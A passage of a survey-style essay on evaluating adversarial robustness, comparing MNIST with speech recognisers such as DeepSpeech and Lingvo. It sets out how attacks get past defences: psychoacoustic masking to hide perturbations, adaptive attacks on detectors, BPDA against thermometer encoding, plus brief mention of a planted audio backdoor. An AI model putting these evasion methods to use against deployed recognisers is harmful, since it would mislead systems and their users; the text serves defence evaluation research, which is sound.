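The formula for relative loudness also works on images. Nearly every MNIST digit contains some white pixels, so its peak is 1, and a limit of 0.3 is 20 log₁₀ 0.3, or about −10.5 dB. Relative to the input's peak, the MNIST attacker may therefore change each value by about ten times as much as the average speech attack needed.

The Euclidean length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so changing all n values by e gives a length of e√n. A digit has 784 values and a four-second clip has 64,000, so √n is 28 for the digit and about 253 for the clip. The same limit per value therefore allows a Euclidean length about nine times larger on the clip than on the digit.

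| | MNIST digit, limit of 0.3 | Four-second clip at −31 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one value, relative to the input's peak | 30% | 2.8% |
| Relative loudness | −10.5 dB | −31 dB |
| Largest Euclidean length, with the input's peak set to 1 | 8.4 | 7.1 |

By this last measure the two limits are almost equal. But a typical digit is itself only a little over 9 units long, so the MNIST perturbation can be nearly as large as the digit. Speech perturbations are much smaller than the speech. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, measured them by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the Euclidean lengths of the recording and the perturbation:

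SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended DeepSpeech 2 gave a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 27 dB, so the perturbation's Euclidean norm was about 4.5% of the recording's. Doubling a clip's duration increases both norms but leaves the SNR roughly unchanged, so SNR is a better measure than the perturbation's norm alone for clips of different durations.

SNR and relative loudness are easy to confuse because both are measured in decibels. Olivier and Raj describe the original results on DeepSpeech as SNRs between 30 and 40 dB, although Carlini and Wagner compared peak amplitudes. If the peak of a recording is six times its root-mean-square level, and the peak of a steadier perturbation is twice its own root-mean-square level, a relative loudness of −31 dB corresponds to an SNR of about 21.5 dB.

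Some researchers use an absolute limit instead. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) allowed one of their attacks to change each 16-bit sample by up to 400. This limit is −38 dB relative to a recording that peaks at 32,768, and −20 dB relative to a quiet one that peaks at 4,000.

### One transcript under several criteria

The edits behind the word error rate are substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I, and the length is the number of words N in a reference text:

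WER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, using characters. The result depends on whether the reference is what the speaker said or what the attacker wanted the recogniser to output.

In one of Hussain and colleagues' recordings, the speaker said "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", and the attack made DeepSpeech return "browse to evil dot com". After they passed the adversarial recording through a filter that weakens very high and very low frequencies, DeepSpeech returned "srown to withe cot gom". A researcher who counts exact matches with the target would record a successful defence, but the transcript is useless to the user because it contains none of the nine spoken words. Against the original sentence, five substitutions and four deletions give a WER of 100%. Against the target, the WER is 80%, since only "to" is correct, and the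 CER is about 45%.

Word error rate (WER) does not always reflect how serious a transcription error is. Transcribing "test sentence" as "test sentense" gives a WER of 50% and a character error rate (CER) of 8%, but any reader can correct it. If DeepSpeech had transcribed "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" with "do" in place of "don't", the WER would have been only 11%, even though the meaning would have been reversed.

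The definitions also vary. Insertions can push the WER above 100%, and Olivier and Raj cap it there. Hussain and colleagues calculate the CER using the length of the longer text as the denominator, so it can't exceed 1, and they count an untargeted attack as successful when the CER exceeds 0.5. That threshold is a convention, since a transcript with half its characters wrong may or may not still make sense.

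Another drawback of exact match as a measure of robust accuracy is that it can be low even without an attack. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used Google's Lingvo recogniser, which had a WER of only 4.47% on 1,000 ordinary recordings but got just 58.6% of the sentences entirely right. Robust accuracy based on whole sentences would therefore start at 58.6%, while a good MNIST classifier starts at about 99.7%.

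Detectors need a different measure, usually the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, report an AUC of 0.936 for their detector on Common Voice. A detector with that AUC might catch 80% of adversarial recordings while flagging 10% of ordinary ones. If 10 recordings in 10,000 were adversarial, it would flag 8 of them along with 999 harmless ones. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the recogniser transcribes anything correctly, so it has no equivalent robust accuracy.

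### What listeners hear

Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 leaves a plainly visible grey haze on the black background, so this limit only keeps the digit readable. In speech, attackers usually want a change that listeners won't notice, and the peak of a waveform doesn't predict this well.

One reason is auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. A listener may miss a noise under a loud vowel but hear the same noise in the pause after it. *Dompteur*, a defence paper, also describes masking in time, which happens because the ear has to recover after a loud sound. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) objected that Carlini and Wagner had borrowed their limit from images and ignored human hearing. Their attack used the hearing thresholds that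 MP3 encoders use to decide what to discard.

Qin and colleagues built masking into the attacker's loss function. They split the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and found the strong peaks in each window's spectrum. Each peak raises the level that other sounds nearby must reach to be audible. Adding these effects to the threshold of hearing in silence gives a masking threshold θ(k) for every frequency k. The attack then minimises

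L_net + α · average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

where L_net is Lingvo's loss for the target phrase, p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and α is a weight. The second term is zero wherever the perturbation is below the threshold, so the optimiser gains nothing by making it quieter still.

Minimising this sum from the start was difficult, so the attack first found a small perturbation by Carlini and Wagner's method, with a limit on its peak, and then removed that limit and relied on the masking term instead. The attack raised the weight α when it was succeeding and lowered it when it was failing. The final perturbation could have a higher peak than the first and still be harder to hear. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target sentence.

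Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online, excluded three who failed simple control questions, and ran three versions of a listening test.

| Listeners' answer | Clean recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Called the clip identical to the clean recording | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Picked the clean recording as more natural | not applicable | 82% | 66% |

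The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. Listeners could often tell the masked version from the original when they heard both, judging by the last row, where guessing would give 50%. A victim of an attack would rarely have the original for comparison, so the first row is closer to practice. The middle column bears on the open question of whether people notice Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. Listeners in this test usually did, although they heard attacks on Lingvo, not the DeepSpeech recordings behind the −31 dB figure.

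Later studies support the case against using a single physical measure. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 participants rated speech with adversarial perturbations as better than speech with white noise of the same energy. *TransferBreaker* (2026) analysed about four hours of adversarial Polish speech, all at an SNR of 27 dB. The speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on a computed measure of intelligibility, but only 3.0 out of 4.5 on PESQ, a computed measure of sound quality. The paper attributes the lower PESQ score mainly to a faint hiss in the pauses between words.

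Such scores only approximate human judgement. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) collected ratings from 200 volunteers to check objective measures on music, then trained a new measure. Even human ratings need care, because a change to the audio can leave the words intact but damage something else. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) collected separate ratings for sound quality, content and the speaker's voice, and one attack scored 3.32 out of 5 for content but 1.66 for voice.

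Claims that people cannot hear a change can also be stronger than the evidence. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), 15 audio researchers compared 12 pairs of clips, and their accuracy was not significantly above chance. The paper acknowledges that a less conservative statistical test might have found a difference. *GhostWord* (2026) studied a different kind of attack, a backdoor created by planting a sound pattern in training data. Its 20 listeners identified the altered word in 42.4% of 1,000 trials. The paper calls this only modestly above guessing, but guessing among the four possible answers would give 25%, and listeners chose the altered word more than twice as often as either unaltered one.

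A limit on the waveform can also rule out changes that nobody would hear. Delaying a 500 Hz tone by one millisecond doesn't change how it sounds, but it turns every crest into a trough, so the difference between the two waveforms peaks 6 dB above the tone. This matters for attacks such as the one in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), which generates the audio with a vocoder (a program that turns speech features into a waveform) and uses a perceptual objective to keep it close to the original. MNIST has a similar problem, since moving a digit one pixel to the side changes some pixels by nearly the full range.

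### The Cambridge poster's list

Cahill and colleagues asked which measure of robustness suits a speech recogniser and listed five candidates: the number of iterations before an attack succeeds, the mean distortion, the success rate, accuracy as a function of the share of adversarial inputs, and formal verification.

The number of iterations is the weakest of these measures, for both digits and speech. It depends on the optimiser and its step size, and a defence can raise it merely by making gradients erratic. It is a reasonable measure of how much computation an attack needs, but attackers who have the model can usually run the attack for longer.

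Mean distortion still makes sense for sequences if every attack reaches the same goal. Olivier and Raj use SNR as their main measure for targeted attacks, which have no size limit, and use the WER there mainly to check that the attack ran properly. If some attacks fail, the mean becomes unreliable. A defence that stops only the attacks needing loud perturbations leaves the quiet ones in the average, so it looks worse than no defence. Averaging decibels also understates loud perturbations. The mean of −15 dB and −45 dB is −30 dB, or 3.2% of the recording's peak, but the two perturbations peak at 18% and 0.6%, which average to about 9%.

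A report of an attack's success rate should state the limit on the perturbation's size and, for speech, also the decoder, the set of targets and the rule for near misses. A curve over many size limits is the most informative way to report the results. Olivier and Raj plotted one for projected gradient descent (PGD), an untargeted attack that takes many small steps within a fixed limit. The WER of undefended DeepSpeech 2 rose from 8% without an attack to 63% at an SNR of 35 dB, 89% at 30 dB and 100% at 25 dB. This curve is the nearest counterpart to robust accuracy on MNIST, with the WER in place of the share of wrong labels.

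Plotting accuracy against the share of adversarial inputs adds little. If a model has accuracy A₀ on ordinary inputs and A₁ on adversarial ones, its accuracy at share s is

(1 − s) · A₀ + s · A₁

Plotting accuracy against the share of adversarial examples in the test set gives a straight line between the accuracy on clean inputs and the accuracy on adversarial ones, so a researcher could report just those two numbers. The same holds for word error rate (WER) if the two rates are weighted by the number of words. The share matters more for a detector, because it affects what fraction of the warnings are false alarms.

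### Formal verification of a transcript

An attack can only show that a perturbation of a certain size is enough to change the output. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that this size is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that works, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Formal verification tries to provide a lower bound by proving that no perturbation below some size changes the output.

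Of the two tools the poster names, only Reluplex can produce proofs. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced this solver for networks of ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The user writes the network, the allowed inputs and the forbidden output as a set of constraints, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies all of them. If none exists, the network is proven safe for the allowed inputs. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver extends the simplex algorithm for linear constraints, lets the ReLU constraints be violated temporarily, and repairs them as it goes. Where repair is not enough, it splits a ReLU into its two linear cases. *Reluplex* first tested the solver on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

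DeepSpeech is a bad fit for verification. Its four ordinary hidden layers alone have about 1.6 million unit activations for a four-second clip, and its LSTM layer uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Its output is also harder to verify. A verifier could prove that the most probable symbol stays the same in all 200 frames, which would guarantee the transcript under greedy decoding but not under beam search. With 28 symbols, this takes 5,400 comparisons, while a digit takes nine. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because different symbol sequences can give the same transcript. For example, "aab" and "abb" both reduce to "ab".

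*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed CLEVER, which estimates how large a perturbation an attacker needs. It samples gradients around an input and uses extreme value theory to estimate how fast the model's scores can change there. A large gap between scores that change slowly suggests that the attacker needs a large perturbation. Goodfellow showed that gradient masking makes this estimate too high. In response, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) extended CLEVER in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by approximating the gradient of non-differentiable input transformations, but the resulting score is still an estimate.

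For an untargeted attack, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* describes it, CLEVER takes the smallest score over all wrong classes. This requires nine calculations for a digit, but 10²⁸³ transcripts are far too many to score. A score for one chosen phrase seems possible, using the gap between its CTC loss and that of the current transcript as the margin, but it would apply only to that phrase.

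Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, verified only speech models that assign a single label to a spoken word. Their verifier, PROVER, computes linear bounds on the values that each step could produce and carries those bounds through the feature extraction and the LSTM. If the correct label's score stays above all the others within these bounds, the proof is complete. If not, the model may still be safe, because the bounds include values that no real input produces.

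PROVER was also tested on MNIST, with each image cut into slices for an LSTM to read in order. With two layers of 32 units, it certified 89% of the tested digits at a perturbation limit of 0.013, or about −38 dB. On spoken digits, with the same number of layers and units, a simpler version of PROVER certified 70% at −80 dB. Both models return one of ten labels, so a sequence output cannot explain the gap. Feature extraction explains some of the difficulty, because cruder bounds on that step alone reduced the 70% to 20%. The spoken digits also had about 15 frames, compared with four slices per image, and PROVER's bounds loosen with every step. For a set of 35 spoken words, PROVER certified 46% at −100 dB, a change smaller than one step of a 16-bit recording even at full volume.

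For whole transcripts, Olivier and Raj turn the sequence into a yes-or-no question: is the transcript within a word error rate k of some sentence s? Their recogniser adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the recording. If the answer is yes with probability p above one half, it remains yes more than half the time for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

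where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The threshold k is essential, because the exact transcript is too unstable: at a noise level of −15 dB, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. *Center Smoothing* (2021) develops a more general method for outputs that a distance can compare, and Olivier and Raj think it might give tighter bounds. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) also uses edit distance, but to limit changes to the input of a classifier that returns one label.

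The guarantee covers only small changes to a long recording. With σ = 0.01, p = 0.99 and samples between −1 and 1, R is about 0.023. Spread evenly over 64,000 samples, this lets each sample change by about three 16-bit steps, some 300 times less than a perturbation at −31 dB on a full-volume clip. Olivier and Raj could not compute such certificates in practice, because each sentence would need tens of thousands of runs of the recogniser. A certificate also guarantees only that the transcript s is stable, not that it matches what the speaker said.

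## MNIST defences that failed on other images

Some defences that work on MNIST's handwritten digits fail on small colour photographs. If such a defence also fails on speech, that is little evidence of a problem specific to speech. After MNIST, researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Both datasets give the classifier a grid of pixels and require one of ten labels, so a defence that works on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10 probably depended on the simplicity of MNIST.

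### Ten detectors on digits and photographs

Several months before they attacked DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers by other researchers. They first attacked each detector as if they did not know about it, using their ordinary image attack. Then they attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, using a loss function that rewarded fooling both the detector and the classifier. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length, which averaged 2.05 on MNIST and roughly 0.2 on CIFAR-10 without any detector.

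The informed attacker beat all ten detectors. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. Results for several detectors differed greatly between the datasets.

| Detector | Unaware attacker, MNIST | Unaware attacker, CIFAR-10 | Perturbation needed by informed attacker, MNIST | Perturbation needed by informed attacker, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
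| Extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, with 40% false alarms | 1.1 times as long | under 1.05 times |
| Principal components of the pixels | caught | no detectable difference | no figure given | already useless |
| Kernel density | caught | not caught | 1.9 times | already useless |
| Dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught | 1.8 times | about 5 times |

Principal component analysis rewrites an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed the detector in the second row, noticed that adversarial digits put unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner found the same effect and traced it to the border of the image. MNIST digits are surrounded by a black border, and the last patterns consist almost entirely of border pixels because these are almost always zero. An ordinary attack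 turns some of these pixels faintly grey, which increases the weights on those patterns. The detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black, and photographs have no such border.

Kernel density estimation compares an image's activations in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if it lies far from all of them. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time, so no threshold could have worked. Carlini and Wagner think the method amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, a kind of model already known to resist attack fairly well on MNIST.

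They concluded that MNIST has somewhat different security properties from CIFAR-10 and that nobody should evaluate a defence on MNIST alone. Defences that their inventors had tested only on MNIST were typically useless on CIFAR-10, less effective on it than the other defences, or incompatible with an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier.

The dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues is an exception to this pattern because it caught more attacks on photographs than on digits. Whether it worked better on photographs depends on the measure. An informed attacker needed a perturbation of length 3.68 on MNIST, which is about 40% of the length of a typical digit and close to visible. On CIFAR-10, the detector raised the required length about fivefold, but only to 1.1, and Carlini and Wagner could not see a perturbation of that size. If colour values average around half of full brightness, a CIFAR-10 image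 is about 28 units long, so the perturbation is about 4% of the image's length.

Their first informed attack on this detector failed, with 60% of the adversarial examples still caught, because of its loss function. The loss used the network's probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance the detector's term against the size of the perturbation. They replaced it with the sum of their usual losses over several copies of the network, each with a different fixed selection of units switched off, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. The failed adaptive attack on DeepSpeech's dropout detector may also have needed a better loss function, so its failure is not strong evidence that the detector is robust.

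### One pixel through a threshold

A much simpler defence relies on nearly all MNIST pixels being close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). It sets every value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1 before the network receives the image.

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3. If the attacker lowers a pixel in the middle of a pen stroke from 0.95 to 0.65, the threshold still turns it into 1. A background pixel raised from 0.02 to 0.32 still becomes 0. The attacker can flip only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, and most of those are at the grey edges of strokes.

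Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Under their strongest combination of attacks with this limit, an ordinary network got none of the digits right, while one trained and tested on thresholded digits got 64% right. Without an attack, thresholding lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.5%.

Thresholding does not help if the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. With a limit of 1.5 on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, an attacker can change nine pixels by 0.5 each, because 9 × 0.5² = 1.5². This can push nine purely black pixels over the threshold, or more pixels if some start out grey. Under attacks within this limit, the thresholded network classified 3% of images correctly, compared with 8% for the ordinary network.

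Like any rounding, thresholding hides the gradient, so it can also seem more robust than it is. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean size of 1.5, an iterative attack that estimated the gradient by trying tiny changes left the thresholded network with 50% accuracy. The same attack with the straight-through estimator, which also got past MP3 compression, left it with 11%. This problem was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking.

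### Photographs and waveforms have no empty middle

The values in a photograph spread over the whole range, so two levels would destroy most of the picture. More levels preserve it, but they also let the attacker back in. Suppose the levels are s apart and the attacker can raise each value by e, where e is smaller than s. If the values are spread evenly, a fraction e/s of them lies close enough to the next boundary to cross it, and each of those jumps by a full step s. The average rise is

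(e/s) × s = e

which is the same as without rounding. For example, with steps of 0.125 and a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, a quarter of the values jump by 0.125 and the rest stay put. An attacker who knows the boundaries also knows which values will jump. On MNIST the calculation fails, because so few values lie near the boundary.

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. It certifies that rounding pixels is robust on data as simple as MNIST, whatever method the attacker uses, and argues that it is unlikely to be robust on CIFAR-10. Even rounding schemes whose levels were chosen to suit the data did poorly against attacks that approximated the gradient that rounding removes. Thermometer encoding, another defence that sorts pixel values into levels, has the same difficulty with values near the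 boundary between two levels.

A 16-bit audio sample can take 65,536 values, and speech samples cluster around zero, not at the two extremes. A threshold at zero would keep only the sign of each sample and sit where samples are most common. If a recording peaks at 10,000, a perturbation at −31 dB, the average in Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, peaks at about 282. It can move a sample from 150 to −132, which flips its sign.

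Finer rounding has the same problem as on photographs. The steps must be at least 564 wide to absorb a change of 282 in either direction, even for a sample exactly in the middle of its interval. With steps of that width, a sample of 1,200 rounds to 1,128. If the attacker raises it by 282 to 1,482, it rounds to 1,692, so the defence doubles the change to 564. Rounding also shifts the samples of ordinary recordings by up to 282, as much as the perturbation's peak. Some researchers have tried quantising audio anyway, but they can't expect it to give protection with as little harm to clean inputs as a threshold does on MNIST.

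Thresholding fails on photographs because of how their values are distributed, and recordings share that distribution. A researcher who sees thresholding work on MNIST and fail on DeepSpeech therefore has no reason to attribute the failure to CTC or the recurrent layer.

### What robust MNIST networks learn

The strongest MNIST defence of the period was adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST, but 46% on CIFAR-10. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are commonly limited to changing each pixel by 8/255, about a tenth of the usual MNIST limit, so the photographs may have been harder to defend even against much smaller changes.

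Schott and colleagues asked whether the MNIST network had learned what digits look like. They compared it with their own model, analysis by synthesis (ABS), which trains a separate generative model for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, ABS searches each digit's model for the settings that best reproduce the image, starting from the best of 8,000 random points and then taking 50 steps of gradient descent. It then picks the digit whose model fits the image best. A second version thresholds the pixels first. The table gives accuracy under the best attack found for each image.

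| | Ordinary network | Thresholded network | Adversarially trained network | ABS | ABS with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Every pixel may change by 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Euclidean length up to 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Up to 12 pixels may change by any amount | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Adversarial training did best against the kind of perturbation it had trained on. It was the worst of the five against an attacker who could change only a few pixels, and changing four pixels was typically enough to fool it. Its lead in the second row also depends on the limit. If the limit had been 0.35 instead of 0.3, the thresholded version of ABS would have been well ahead. The median perturbation that fooled the adversarially trained network was 0.34, the same as for plain thresholding.

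The adversarially trained network also classified unrecognisable images as digits with high confidence. Schott and colleagues made these images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence in a chosen digit reached at least 90%. ABS did not classify images far from its training data with such confidence, and many of its adversarial examples looked halfway between two digits, so a person might also hesitate over them.

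The choice of attack changed the results as much as the choice of defence. The adversarially trained network's developers had reported that fooling it took image changes with a median Euclidean length of more than 5. Schott and colleagues needed 4.8 with their own gradient attack of the same type, but only 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves along the border between labels towards the original.

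ABS also scales poorly. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack, while the ordinary classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked reached 91.5%. Speech would be harder still, because the design needs one generative model per possible answer, which is infeasible for whole transcripts. Someone would have to rebuild it around letters or sounds, and its MNIST results would then be weak evidence about the new model.

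### The 2019 guidelines

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to say so if a defence works in only one domain, and otherwise to consider testing it in at least one domain other than images. They suggest audio as an easy comparison because its inputs, like images, are high-dimensional and mostly continuous, whereas text is discrete. Their checklist has no rule about which image dataset to use.

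"Easy" is fair for the input but not for the output, which was what forced the redesign of Feinman's dropout detector for DeepSpeech.

According to the guidelines, the same perturbation limit can also affect datasets differently. People can often still read an MNIST digit after every pixel has changed by up to 0.3, but a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so if a defence still beats random guessing at that limit, the attack used to test it was faulty. The median Euclidean distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is below 9, so any claim of median robustness above 9 in Euclidean distance must also be wrong.

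For speech, the equivalent check is to raise the limit until the attacker can replace the recording with someone saying the target phrase. If the attack still fails, either the attack is broken or the recogniser cannot transcribe the phrase.

Carlini and colleagues put most weight on adaptive attacks. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they report that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making that clear in their study of ten detectors. They also treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking when an attack without gradients beats one with gradients, as the Boundary Attack did on the adversarially trained MNIST network. They recommend testing a randomised defence with its randomness fixed, because an attack that fails even then is probably at fault. DeepSpeech's dropout detector could be tested this way by dropping the same units on every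 run.

### MNIST as a first test

The argument for testing defences on MNIST is that experiments take little compute and that a defence which fails on digits is unlikely to work on anything harder. The first point is hard to dispute, since a small network can classify digits, while Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour to make a single adversarial recording. A researcher can try many attacks on MNIST in the time it takes to try one on speech, and the quality of a test depends heavily on how many attacks the researcher tries.

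MNIST is also still hard enough to reveal failures. Schott and colleagues found no existing network that was both accurate on it and robust in a way that made sense to a person, though they acknowledge that many people consider it a toy dataset.

The second part is a prediction, and the ten-detector study allows a rough test of it. Four detectors that failed on MNIST also failed on CIFAR-10:

- The extra class barely slowed an informed attacker on either dataset.
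- A separate network trained to recognise adversarial examples gave almost the same results.
- A detector based on principal components of the hidden layers caught 62% of attacks on MNIST with 37% false alarms, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false alarms.
- A statistical test that compares whole sets of images found no difference between 100 adversarial digits and 100 ordinary ones, and none on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images.

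Dropout is the exception, at least by detection rate. A cutoff of 90% of adversarial digits detected would have ruled out dropout, at 75%, and kept the extra class, at 98.5%. Yet Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. The extra class was among the least effective. The informed attack on MNIST would have ranked the two correctly, since its perturbations were 1.8 times as long for dropout and 1.1 times as long for the extra class.

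So MNIST is a reasonable way to screen defences if the attacker knows the defence, but a poor one otherwise. This conclusion is based on a handful of detectors, all from the early years of the field. A defence's success on MNIST is much less informative than its failure, as the examples of kernel density and the black margin show.

MNIST results are an even weaker guide to how defences will perform on speech. Some defences, such as comparing the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole, have no MNIST version. Others could fail on digits and appear to hold on speech only because the attack is harder to build. Such a defence may last only until someone develops a better attack, as was true of speech recognisers in 2017.

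### Small problems in 2025 and 2026

Robustness research has since moved largely to language models, and some of the same researchers now argue for working on small problems. In *Position* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe even robustness to small bounded perturbations as largely unsolved after a decade. They think the newer problems are worse. For example, nobody has formally defined the "harmful" text that a chatbot should not produce, and an attacker may type anything. Gradients also help less with discrete text, so people still find better attacks by hand than programs do. This makes it hard to tell whether a defence works or the testers have missed an attack.

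They accept that attacks on messy real systems are worth publishing when the danger is clear. But for research that aims at understanding, they recommend well-defined problems where researchers can measure progress, and they ask authors to state which of the two aims a paper has. They also present the opposing view that the field may look stuck only because it has moved from simplified proxies to real security problems, where attackers are not bound by a limit on their perturbations.

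Rando and colleagues argue for studying small problems, which is different from arguing for small datasets. By their criteria, a targeted attack on a speech recogniser is fairly well defined, because the transcript either matches the target or does not, a limit on loudness bounds the attacker, and the waveform is continuous enough for gradient descent. Testing on speech takes more resources than testing on MNIST, but it keeps most of the precision that they find lacking in work on language models. Precision alone doesn't make a good test, since MNIST's limit of 0.3 per pixel is also precise, and a single threshold still raises a network's accuracy from 0% to 64%.

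## Six defences proposed for a test on MNIST and DeepSpeech

In their poster, Cahill and colleagues ask three questions: which measure of robustness suits a speech recogniser, how well current defences work on one, and whether adversarial recordings made for one recogniser also fool another trained separately. To answer the second, they planned to attack an undefended MNIST classifier and an undefended DeepSpeech, then repeat the attacks with each of six defences. The poster gives no results.

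Results may exist, but no dissertation with the finished comparison appears to be public. The University of Cambridge's *2017 - 2018 Course Highlights* lists the title among the dissertations of a master's course in machine learning, but marks it only "(Poster)". The next year's students showed their posters in June and handed in dissertations in August, according to the university's *Posters from the Advanced Machine Learning module, June 2019*. If 2018 followed the same calendar, the poster came about two months before the end of the project, which would explain why it contains only plans.

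One of the six defences is adversarial training. The other five change how the network receives or processes its input, and all five interfere with the attacker's gradient. Researchers have attacked two of these five, and close relatives of the other three, on images. The nearest published experiment on DeepSpeech uses dropout, which is related to activation pruning. Any other prediction about how these defences would perform on speech has to come from reasoning about how the network works.

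### Thermometer encoding

A network normally receives a pixel's brightness as one number and multiplies it by a weight, so the pixel's contribution is proportional to its brightness. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed this kind of linearity for adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding is meant to break the linearity by replacing the number with a row of zeros and ones. The poster gives two examples with ten levels.

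| Value | Rounded to | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.15 | 0100000000 | 0111111111 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 0000001111 |

The one-hot code has a single 1, which marks the level that contains the value. Any two different levels differ in exactly two positions, so the code loses the information that 0.13 is closer to 0.25 than to 0.66. The thermometer code also has a 1 in every later position. The codes for 0.13 and 0.66 differ in five positions because the values are five levels apart. Each position has its own weight, so the network can learn a step function of any shape instead of a straight line.

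Raising a pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves its code unchanged, and raising it to 0.7 flips one position. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack has no gradient to follow. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman and colleagues (2018) combined the encoding with adversarial training, using their own attack, which searches over the codes. They reported that accuracy under the strongest white-box attack then known rose from 93.2% to 94.3% on MNIST and from 50% to 79% on CIFAR-10. The much larger gain on CIFAR-10's photographs would have reassured someone worried about results that hold only on MNIST.

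Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), generalises the straight-through estimator. The attacker runs the real network forwards, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For position k of a ten-level code, the approximation is

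min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

With x = 0.66, this has a slope of 1 for k = 1 to 6 and a slope of 0 for the rest. The pixel's gradient is then the sum of the gradients at those six positions. (The paper fills the code from the other end, writing 0.66 as 1111110000, which carries the same information. It also claims that rounding the approximation down gives the code, but it has to be rounded up.)

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 0.031.

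| | Attack by Buckman and colleagues | Attack with BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner think this is because Buckman and colleagues had trained the network against a weak attack. The original results already contained a warning sign, because adversarial images made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full knowledge of the defence lowered it only to 80%.

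Nobody repeated this test on MNIST, because the study used only the larger dataset for any defence said to work on both. The 94.3% on digits may therefore be too high as well.

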